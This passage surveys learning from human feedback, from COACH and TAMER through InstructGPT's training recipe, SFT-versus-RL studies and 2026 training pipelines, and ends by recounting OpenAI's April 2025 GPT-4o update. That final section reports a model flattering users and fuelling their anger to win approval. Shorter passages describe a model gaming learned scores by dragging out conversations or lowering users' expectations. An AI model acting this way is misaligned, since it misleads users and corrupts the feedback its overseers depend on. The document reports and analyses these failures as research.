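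The advantage function, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, reproduces all three. Suppose that from one square, crossing the green is worth 0 in the long run, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. To keep these invented values fixed, assume that the dog already behaves perfectly everywhere else. Only its habit on this square changes:

| The dog's habit on this square | Advantage of crossing the green | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest route |
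|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always crosses the green | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Crosses half the time, otherwise takes the shortest route | −5 | +1 | +5 |
| Crosses one time in ten, otherwise takes the shortest route | −9 | −3 | +1 |
| Almost always takes the shortest route | −10 | −4 | 0 |

Praise for the shortest route shrinks from 10 to 0 as the dog learns it. Feedback for the detour falls from +6 to −4. Larger changes in behaviour receive larger numbers throughout.

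These strategies also have practical uses. Fading praise lets the trainer stop pressing keys without announcing that training is over. Strong reactions show the learner what matters most, and rewards for improvement guide it even when it is far from the right behaviour.

### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

COACH adapts a common type of reinforcement learning called actor-critic. The actor is the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The critic is a second component that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and the actor shifts accordingly. Since the critic's output is an estimate of the advantage, and people's feedback resembles the advantage, MacGlashan and colleagues removed the critic and used the trainer's signal $f$ instead:

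$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes the chosen action more probable. The signal determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. For example, with two equally likely actions, one parameter and a step size $\alpha$ of 1, a reward of +1 raises the action's probability from 50% to about 62%, and a punishment of −1 lowers it to about 38%.

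If the trainer's signal equals the advantage on average, the rule increases the expected return until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change to the policy would help. The same holds if she reports the action's full value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, because the two signals differ by an amount that depends only on the situation, and such a difference doesn't change the average direction of the update.

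The learner never adds up future feedback, because COACH treats each piece of feedback as an advantage, which is already a difference between two returns. The trainer therefore has to take account of the future herself, as with TAMER. She also has to know what the learner would normally do, which she can only estimate by watching it.

For a robot that acts many times per second, the rule needs two additions. COACH applies each signal to the action taken $d$ steps earlier, to allow for reaction time, and keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions:

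$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f_t\, e$$

A λ near 0 applies the feedback only to the latest action, while a λ near 1 spreads it over a long history. The trainer can choose between traces, for example by using one button for a single move and another for a whole manoeuvre.

### Training a robot with a ball and a cylinder

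MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the co-authors trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action taken one second before the feedback received about a fifth of the credit. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action taken a minute before the feedback still received 83%.

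The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes: following a pink ball, approaching the ball when it was far and backing away when it was near, hiding from it, going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and driving to the cylinder. The trainer taught the last behaviour with a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4, which reinforced the whole approach. The robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball.

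TAMER learned the three behaviours that involved only the ball and failed at the other two. It also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove off. If TAMER had learned to predict a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a single reward of 1 would lower the prediction for staying, eventually below 3. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the rewarded action more likely.

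The trainer knew the algorithm and used the strategies it was made for, so the experiment shows what COACH can do with an expert trainer rather than how well it would work for most people. The experiment also did not train the robot from demonstrations. Steering it to the ball with the same controller would have been easy, and a demonstration means the same thing however well the learner is behaving. But such a demonstration would not have shown the robot how to correct its own mistakes. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest combining the two, using demonstrations to establish a policy and feedback to refine it.

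### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot's policy was simple and used image features that the researchers had designed by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with a neural network that learned from images in the game Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, part of the network learned to compress images beforehand, so the trainer's signals only had to adjust two small layers.

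The program also stores feedback for reuse, in windows of up to ten steps that each end with a reward or punishment. It repeatedly trains on random batches of these windows. Because the policy has changed since the trainer gave the feedback, the program weights each update by how much more or less likely the stored actions have become. This weighting doesn't change the feedback itself, so a reward that meant "better than before" keeps its value after the learner has improved. That fits poorly with COACH's premise that feedback judges an action relative to the learner's current behaviour.

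The last change was a bonus for keeping the action probabilities close to equal, so that a few feedback signals could change which action was most likely. The original COACH sometimes came to favor one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could make it switch to another.

Two of the researchers acted as trainers. With fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training, the Deep COACH agent learned to walk to a gold block in one task and to patrol the edge of a room in another. The original COACH, working from the same compressed images, did not reliably learn either task. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but it needed many signals before its behaviour changed, and it stopped often while patrolling. The trainers gave Deep COACH less feedback as it improved. Their early feedback was mostly punishment, unlike the generous feedback people gave TAMER agents.

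### What E-COACH adds

The convergence argument for COACH assumes that people report advantages. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* considers two other types of trainer as well: one who gives the immediate reward for each step, and one who gives 1 for the action she would have chosen and 0 for any other. The original COACH can settle on a poor policy with either of these because it ignores the discount factor, γ. Suppose going left brings 4 points now and 10 on the next step, while going right brings 10 now and nothing later. Going left is better only if γ exceeds 0.6, but COACH favours it whatever γ is, because it behaves as though γ were 1.

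The proposed variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and keeps a trace that doesn't fade within an episode. This makes it converge with all three trainers, for different reasons:

- With immediate rewards, the trace credits each action with everything that follows it, so the average update matches that of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that maximises the discounted return.
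- With advantages, the later signals average out to zero, because a policy is on average no better than itself. Only the action's own advantage remains.
- With 1s and 0s, a learner that always agrees with the trainer earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and every disagreement removes a term.

A learner can therefore add up feedback without knowing which of these it is getting, provided the trainer is consistent. Convergence here means reaching a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot from which the policy could still improve. The third argument also assumes that the task never ends. If approval stops at the goal, a learner can earn more 1s by alternating right and wrong moves than by reaching the goal, as in the positive circuits that caused far-sighted TAMER agents to fail.

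### Feedback as evidence about the right action

In an earlier approach, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, drop the idea of a score altogether. (The name is also that of the training strategy above, but the two are unrelated.) Their trainer says "right" or "wrong", and each label is a piece of evidence that may be mistaken. If she labels actions correctly with probability $C$, and an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is the right one is

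$$\frac{C^\Delta}{C^\Delta + (1-C)^\Delta}$$

If the trainer is correct 80% of the time and has given three more approvals than disapprovals, this gives 0.512/0.520, or about 98%. If $C = 0.5$, the result is always 50%, because her labels are no better than coin tosses.

The learner also gains experience from the game's own rewards, and the method, Advise, combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. If there are two possible actions and experience alone gives the first a 30% chance of being best, three net approvals from the same trainer raise that chance to about 96%.

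Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise learned fastest in both games. When the teacher was right only 55% of the time, three competing methods that converted labels into rewards made the Pac-Man agent learn more slowly than it would have without feedback, while Advise stayed close to that baseline. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and got 80% of those labels right, one competitor did better than Advise in Pac-Man.

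The dog experiment contradicts Advise's assumption that mistakes are random noise around a fixed right answer. Participants rewarded the detour when it was an improvement, although it was never the best route. Advise would count those rewards as evidence that the detour is right, and it would take ten later disapprovals to cancel ten early approvals. COACH does not keep such a count, but it also cannot discount feedback from a careless trainer.

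### Feedback as guidance

COACH, TAMER and Advise all treat a signal as a comment on something the learner has done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) found that people also use it to suggest what the learner should do next. Eighteen people taught Sophie, the virtual cook in the kitchen experiment mentioned earlier, to bake a cake. They could use the mouse to send her a positive or negative message at any time, and click on an object to show what the message was about. The researchers told them clearly that messages were feedback and that nobody could tell Sophie what to do.

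Many participants used rewards to guide Sophie's next action anyway. For eight of them, fewer than half of the messages about an object concerned the last object she had used. The clearest evidence comes from when Sophie faced the shelf with an empty bowl or baking tray on it. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded one of these objects, apparently to make her pick it up, although she had done nothing with either that deserved praise. An ordinary learning algorithm credits such a reward to her last action.

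Participants also adjusted to the learner, but differently from the people who trained the dog. The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and in interviews people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Sophie explored almost at random and then improved in jumps, usually after a failure sent her back to the start. Many people gradually stopped clicking on objects because they correctly noticed that it made no difference.

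So feedback doesn't always taper off, and the advantage function can't fully explain how people teach. A trainer's signals depend on what she thinks the learner knows and what she thinks it can understand.

### When a program mistakes advantage for reward

Much of the later work asks people to compare two short clips of behaviour instead of scoring actions one by one. Programs that learn from these comparisons usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* works out what happens if people instead prefer the clip with better decisions.

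In one example task, an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Almost anyone would prefer the first clip, but the usual model predicts a random choice because both clips have a total reward of −2. In the second clip, the agent wastes two steps and will need two more to get back, so it loses 4 points compared with perfect play. This loss is called regret, and it equals the negative of the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, added up over the clip. Regret compares the agent's actions with the best possible behaviour, whereas COACH compares an action with the learner's current behaviour.

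Both theories lead to the same fitting procedure. The program looks for a function $g$ such that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_1 g \,-\, \sum_2 g\right)}}$$

$g$ is a reward function if people judge by total reward, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. In the second case, a program that maximises the sum of $g$ over time uses the advantage as a reward.

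This does no harm if the advantage is learned perfectly. The best action in any situation has an advantage of exactly 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so the highest possible total is 0, and only optimal behaviour achieves it. This is true for any discount factor. Learning also becomes easier, because the immediate score already shows which action is best. The planning is unnecessary, however, since the program could just take the action with the highest $g$.

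Errors in $g$ cause problems. Comparisons between clips of equal length determine only differences in $g$, so adding the same constant to every value fits the data equally well. In the example, a step forward has a true advantage of 0 and a step back −2. If 1.5 is added to both, stepping forward and back becomes a positive circuit that earns a net +1 each time. A program that maximises the undiscounted sum of $g$ will then never reach the goal, while one that just picks the action with the higher value, 1.5 over −0.5, will. If the constant instead makes every loop negative, the first program will end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue.

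The paper checks this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with simulated preferences based on regret. In 1,005 runs, both ways of using $g$ performed equally well. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which did better. A partial remedy is to let the clips continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for every further step. This fixes the constant more firmly and moves the best value in each situation closer to 0.

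For language models, the analysis offers a justification for setting γ to 0, which developers had left unexplained. If the learned scores are rewards, this ignores the rest of the conversation for no good reason. If they are optimal advantages, choosing the reply with the highest score is the right thing to do, and the code stays the same. (Training may still reward the model token by token within a reply, but that is a way of searching for a good reply and involves no further contact with the user.)

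The justification still depends on raters who think about where the conversation is going. It also doesn't apply if a developer adds up the same scores over a whole conversation, because the arbitrary constant would then matter again, and a chatbot could raise its total by dragging out the conversation or cutting it short.

### Designing for the trainer

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) suggested three changes based on their observations: a channel for people who want to give guidance as well as feedback, behaviour that shows what the learner is about to do or unsure of, and a visible response to errors. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) reported significant improvements on several measures of learning after they added guidance in a second user study, described in a separate paper with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Breazeal and Thomaz also made the agent return to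 its previous state after a punishment, so that the trainer could see that the punishment had registered.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews systems that read feedback from facial expressions, tone of voice or brain signals. The brain produces a recognisable response within half a second after a person sees an error, so a trainer wouldn't need to press anything. But a program has to classify these signals first, and its mistakes add noise to the feedback.

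Designers can slow the learner down as well as correct for people's reaction times. Arumugam and colleagues ran Minecraft at a fifth of its normal speed, which gave their trainers time to watch, decide and respond.

They also made the agent always take its most probable action, although the theory behind their method calls for random choices. Random choices make it hard for a trainer to tell what the agent has learned, and so to judge whether its next action is an improvement. Trainers also need to see their feedback take effect. Arumugam and colleagues expect people to give up if they have to repeat feedback many times before the agent's behaviour changes.

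The remaining option is to change how people give feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, where people compared clips from a delivery game. Some participants saw each clip's total reward or its regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these and practised using it. Both methods moved people's choices significantly towards the intended preference model (p < 0.01). Rewording the question also helped, but only for some models in some settings.

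Displaying the figures requires knowing the true reward function, which would make the human feedback unnecessary. Teaching is more realistic, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained people in the delivery game and then had them judge clips from a different game, about a spaceship. People taught to add up rewards kept doing so in the new game, but people taught to judge by regret did not keep using that method and reported more trouble concentrating. The regret model fits untrained people better, but applying it deliberately means working out the best possible play in an unfamiliar game and comparing each clip with it.

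## Language models: demonstrations first, then human preferences

Deep reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience even for an Atari game, and no trainer could watch all of it and give rewards by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people about less than 1% of what the learner did. A reward model, a neural network trained to predict human judgements, scored the rest. OpenAI later applied this method to language models, but trained them on demonstrations first.

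### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Three processes run at the same time. A policy acts in a game or simulation. A person sees pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the policy learns to collect as much predicted reward as it can.

A simulated one-legged robot learned this way to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. People would struggle to demonstrate the movement because they would have to control the joints of a body very unlike their own, but they can easily see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. A demonstration can still help if the learner doesn't have to copy the controls. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration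 and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a simulated agent that learns a backflip from one video, using a network that rates how closely its movements resemble those in the video.

Christiano and colleagues also tried their method on tasks with an official score, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robot tasks, learning from 700 human comparisons came close to learning from the score. Results with 5,500 comparisons on Atari games were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, learning from human feedback worked better than learning from the official score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

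People had to keep giving feedback as the policy changed. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical scores because they found that consistent comparisons were much easier for people to give. On the robot tasks, the reward model also learned much more easily from comparisons, because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

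Unlike TAMER, this method adds up predicted rewards over time, which could have led to the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found. But Christiano and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agent, because endings reveal something about the goal. This effectively made the tasks continuing, like those in which Knox and Stone's far-sighted robots had succeeded.

A year later, Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), they first trained the agent on human play, then included clips of human play in the comparisons and assumed that these were always better than the agent's clips.

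### The InstructGPT recipe

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet. When asked to write a story about a frog, GPT-3 might produce more requests for stories instead of a story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

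**Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors, the labellers, wrote good replies to prompts. They had written most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to reproduce the replies. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made 16 passes through about 13,000 prompts. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people liked its replies better with more passes. The researchers therefore chose the final version by its reward-model score, so human approval influenced even the model trained only on demonstrations.

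**A reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula as for pairs of clips, converts two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers reply A to reply B:

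$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.6, the difference is 1.4 and the predicted probability that the labeller picks A is 80%. Training minimises $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the choice she made. If she picks A, the loss is 0.22. If she picks B, it is 1.62, and the training update pushes the two scores closer together. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

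The formula assumes that a single scale underlies all the choices. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a group of raters may not have such a scale. Suppose three labellers rank three replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Its reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time.

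**Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model then wrote replies to about 31,000 new prompts, and the reward model scored them without further human help. An algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to raise this quantity:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. If training has made a reply 20 times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the logarithm is 3.0, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the reply loses 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over the model's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty makes the model less likely to move towards strange replies that the reward model overrates.

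The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose replies A and B above were equally likely at the start. With $\beta = 1$, the model produces A about four times as often as B, which matches the labellers' preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces A more than a million times as often. A weak penalty can therefore make the model almost always give the kind of reply that labellers only mildly preferred. This is harmless if they prefer clear answers, but less so if they prefer flattery, as users of GPT-4o did in 2025.

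Reinforcement learning also made the model worse on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on internet text.

### What the labellers preferred, and what they were judging

Labellers preferred the replies of the full 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the demonstration-only model 73% of the time, to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly.

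The full training method used all the demonstrations, added rankings for 33,000 prompts, and took about 12 times as much computation as training on demonstrations alone, so the 73% doesn't show that a ranking is worth more than a demonstration. Ouyang and colleagues did not test what the same labellers could have achieved by writing more demonstrations instead.

Approval here meant the judgement of paid contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions and had to guess what the customer wanted from the prompt alone. They prioritised helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that telling the contractors to reward humility made InstructGPT hedge. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately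 predict this.

### How far ahead the model looks

Each InstructGPT training episode consists of one prompt and one reply. A reply of 200 tokens involves 200 choices, but the reward model scores only the finished text. PPO estimates the likely final score at each point in the reply, so it can reinforce a plain first sentence for leading to a correct answer. Training therefore accounts for a token's effect on the rest of the reply, but not on the user's next message, which comes after the episode has ended.

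This requires labellers to foresee the consequences of a response, as TAMER required of its trainers. Suppose a user says their computer is slow. A list of 12 possible fixes may look more helpful than the question "When did it start?", although the question would solve the problem sooner. If labellers prefer the list, the model learns to give lists.

Multi-turn training treats the whole conversation as one episode. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses feedback that compares entire conversations, because a person judging one reply alone may find it hard to see the reply's long-term effect. Training can then credit the question about the computer for a repair three messages later. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes similar extensions of other preference methods.

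The longer horizon brings back difficulties that single replies avoid. Training requires a real or simulated user who reacts to what the model writes. One verdict covers many replies, so it is harder to tell which of them were responsible for it. The model can also get a better verdict by influencing the user, for example by lowering his expectations early on so that he is satisfied at the end.

Agents that use tools face the same issue on a larger scale, because they may search files, edit code and run programs for hours before a test shows whether the software works.

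### Why judging might work better than showing

Moving from demonstrations to reinforcement learning changes three things at once. The model learns from judgments of answers rather than from example answers, it trains on its own outputs instead of someone else's, and it learns from bad answers as well as good ones by comparing them. Any of these changes could explain why the full recipe did better, and later experiments help to separate their effects.

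Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found a large gap with all three differences in place. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to make 24 from four cards in a card game and to navigate city streets. After briefly fine-tuning it on demonstrations, they continued with either more demonstrations or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. They then tested it on altered versions of the tasks. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, "left" and "right" replaced compass directions. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or the city.

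| Test | At the start | After more demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation by text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation by images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation by images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

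Training on more demonstrations made the model worse at every variation, while reinforcement learning made it better. The reward came from a program that checked the answers, so the result is evidence for training on verdicts in general rather than on human approval specifically. The model could also read the program's response and try again. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the new card values by 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking and by half a point with one.

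Demonstrations were still necessary. Without them, every attempt at reinforcement learning on the card game failed because the model rambled and the program could not find an answer to score. But a model trained on too many demonstrations learned the old rules so rigidly that reinforcement learning could not restore its performance on the new ones.

### Training on the model's own answers

Fine-tuning can damage skills that a model already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. When the models were equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained on demonstrations lost some, most of all in mathematics.

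The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence. A toy example shows why the two methods differ. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, "4" and "8" are both correct. A network that already answers "4" has to switch to "8" if the demonstrations always use "8", but it can keep answering "4" if every correct answer is rewarded.

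Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which set of correct demonstrations would be closest to the network's original behaviour. Training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The forgetting therefore came from copying answers that differed more than necessary from the network's original behaviour, not from copying itself.

They also separated the use of the model's own answers from learning from bad ones. They compared four methods on the science questions:

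| Source of the answers | Learns only from good answers | Learns from good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |
| Elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

GRPO, now a common algorithm, scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. 1–0 Reinforce trains the model only on its own correct answers. The two methods gave similar results, so learning from mistakes made little difference here. The source of the answers had a large effect.

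The answers don't have to be completely fresh. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that generating new ones at the start of each pass through the data is enough, but using only answers from the original model is not. Demonstrations can also guide training on a model's own answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a model with a demonstration in its prompt to teach the same model without the demonstration, which trains on text it has written itself. This gave higher accuracy on new tasks than supervised fine-tuning, with much less forgetting. As in DAgger, the learner receives guidance on its own attempts, and nobody has to rate them.

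### Judging a summary is easier than writing one

Training a model on its own outputs doesn't explain everything. Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of using the same human preferences to train models that summarise online posts. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the policy to make the preferred summary in each pair more likely relative to the other. The second fitted a reward model to the same pairs, had the policy write 25 new summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

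With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher as Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data. In theory the longer route should not help, because the new summaries are labelled by a reward model trained on the old human judgements and so add no new ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy if training is perfect and the two networks can represent the same set of preferences.

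Their explanation is that a good judge is simpler to learn than a good writer. For example, a few routes that reach a maze's exit without going through a wall may be enough to teach a judge what counts as success, while walking the maze requires knowing the right turn at every junction. Once training has found a simple judge, reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that the judge rates highly. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the writer chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the writer.

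The explanation also predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which left little to plan, and the longer route gained at most about one percentage point. They then scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular human summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and could then write it down. The longer route gained nothing in this test. In both tests the policy still trained on its own outputs, so that training cannot fully explain the earlier gain.

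This is good evidence about why a reward model helps, although it comes from one kind of task and fairly small models. It is only indirect evidence about demonstrations, because both methods started from the same demonstrations and learned from the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning.

### When demonstrations do as well

Chu and colleagues' conclusion became a slogan, and several groups have since challenged it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suggest that some earlier experiments stopped training too soon. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions written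 by a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but not much better at anything else, and it did worse on some tests. After eight passes, its score on a coding test rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and its score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 44.1% to 63.3%.

Chu and colleagues' demonstrations had not included such long reasoning. Ren and colleagues found that strong models learned general habits from this reasoning, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. Weaker models mostly learned to write at length. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would be "for educational purposes". The main experiments did not include reinforcement learning, so they show that copying can generalise, but not that it generalises better than reinforcement learning.

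Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, directly compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and examined the effect of the amount of data. In a typical experiment, reinforcement learning generates eight solutions to each problem, while supervised fine-tuning gets one. With one correct solution per problem, fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but fell behind in other kinds of reasoning. It nearly caught up when given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, and drew level when Hou and colleagues added 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of their steps were right. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of sources did better than reinforcement learning.

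Nine-tenths of the solutions in that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Copying them was an excellent way to pass on what that model had learned, but the experiment doesn't show that people could have written equally useful demonstrations. The larger collections also helped with unfamiliar questions because they contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem, but few human demonstrators would write eight solutions to every problem.

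### How laboratories combine the methods in 2026

Developers now use all of these methods in sequence. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and then on-policy distillation, the form of DAgger in which one language model teaches another. Rewards still come from models fitted to human preferences, but an automatic checker can replace these models for tasks such as mathematics and programming. AI feedback can also replace human labels. *Beyond Single-Turn* gives the example of Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises its own replies and the training relies on written principles instead of direct human supervision.

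*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model, describes separate experts for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each expert learns first from high-quality examples and then through GRPO, with reward models suited to its field. Finally, a single model learns from all the experts through on-policy distillation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process with two experts, one for agent tasks and one for alignment. Their short supervised phase mainly teaches them the format of replies and tool calls, along with some initial reasoning habits.

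The order of training stages can vary. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts distillation before reinforcement learning, which combines reward models, automatic checkers and success at whole tasks. Its supervised phase uses both human and synthetic text. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a recipe for small models that run on a user's device, consists of two rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by on-policy distillation, with no separate reinforcement learning stage.

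OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) that the training data include material from users and human trainers, and that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning.

Many training recipes thus end with imitation again, but a model provides the demonstrations instead of a human. If that teacher model was trained with a reward model, the student copies its habits, including any that came from mistaken judgements, even if nobody has rated the student's own replies.

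## GPT-4o in April 2025: when user approval rewarded flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for any model that pursues human approval by appealing to its evaluators' quirks instead of improving its answers, so the term covers more than compliments. OpenAI explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

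### What changed, and what the tests showed

When OpenAI updates its chat models with reinforcement learning, it uses several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update included new ways of using ChatGPT's memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or separates the effects of the changes, so the thumbs data are only a likely cause.

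Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. None of the tests that decide whether a model can launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their comments were more about tone and style than sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it.

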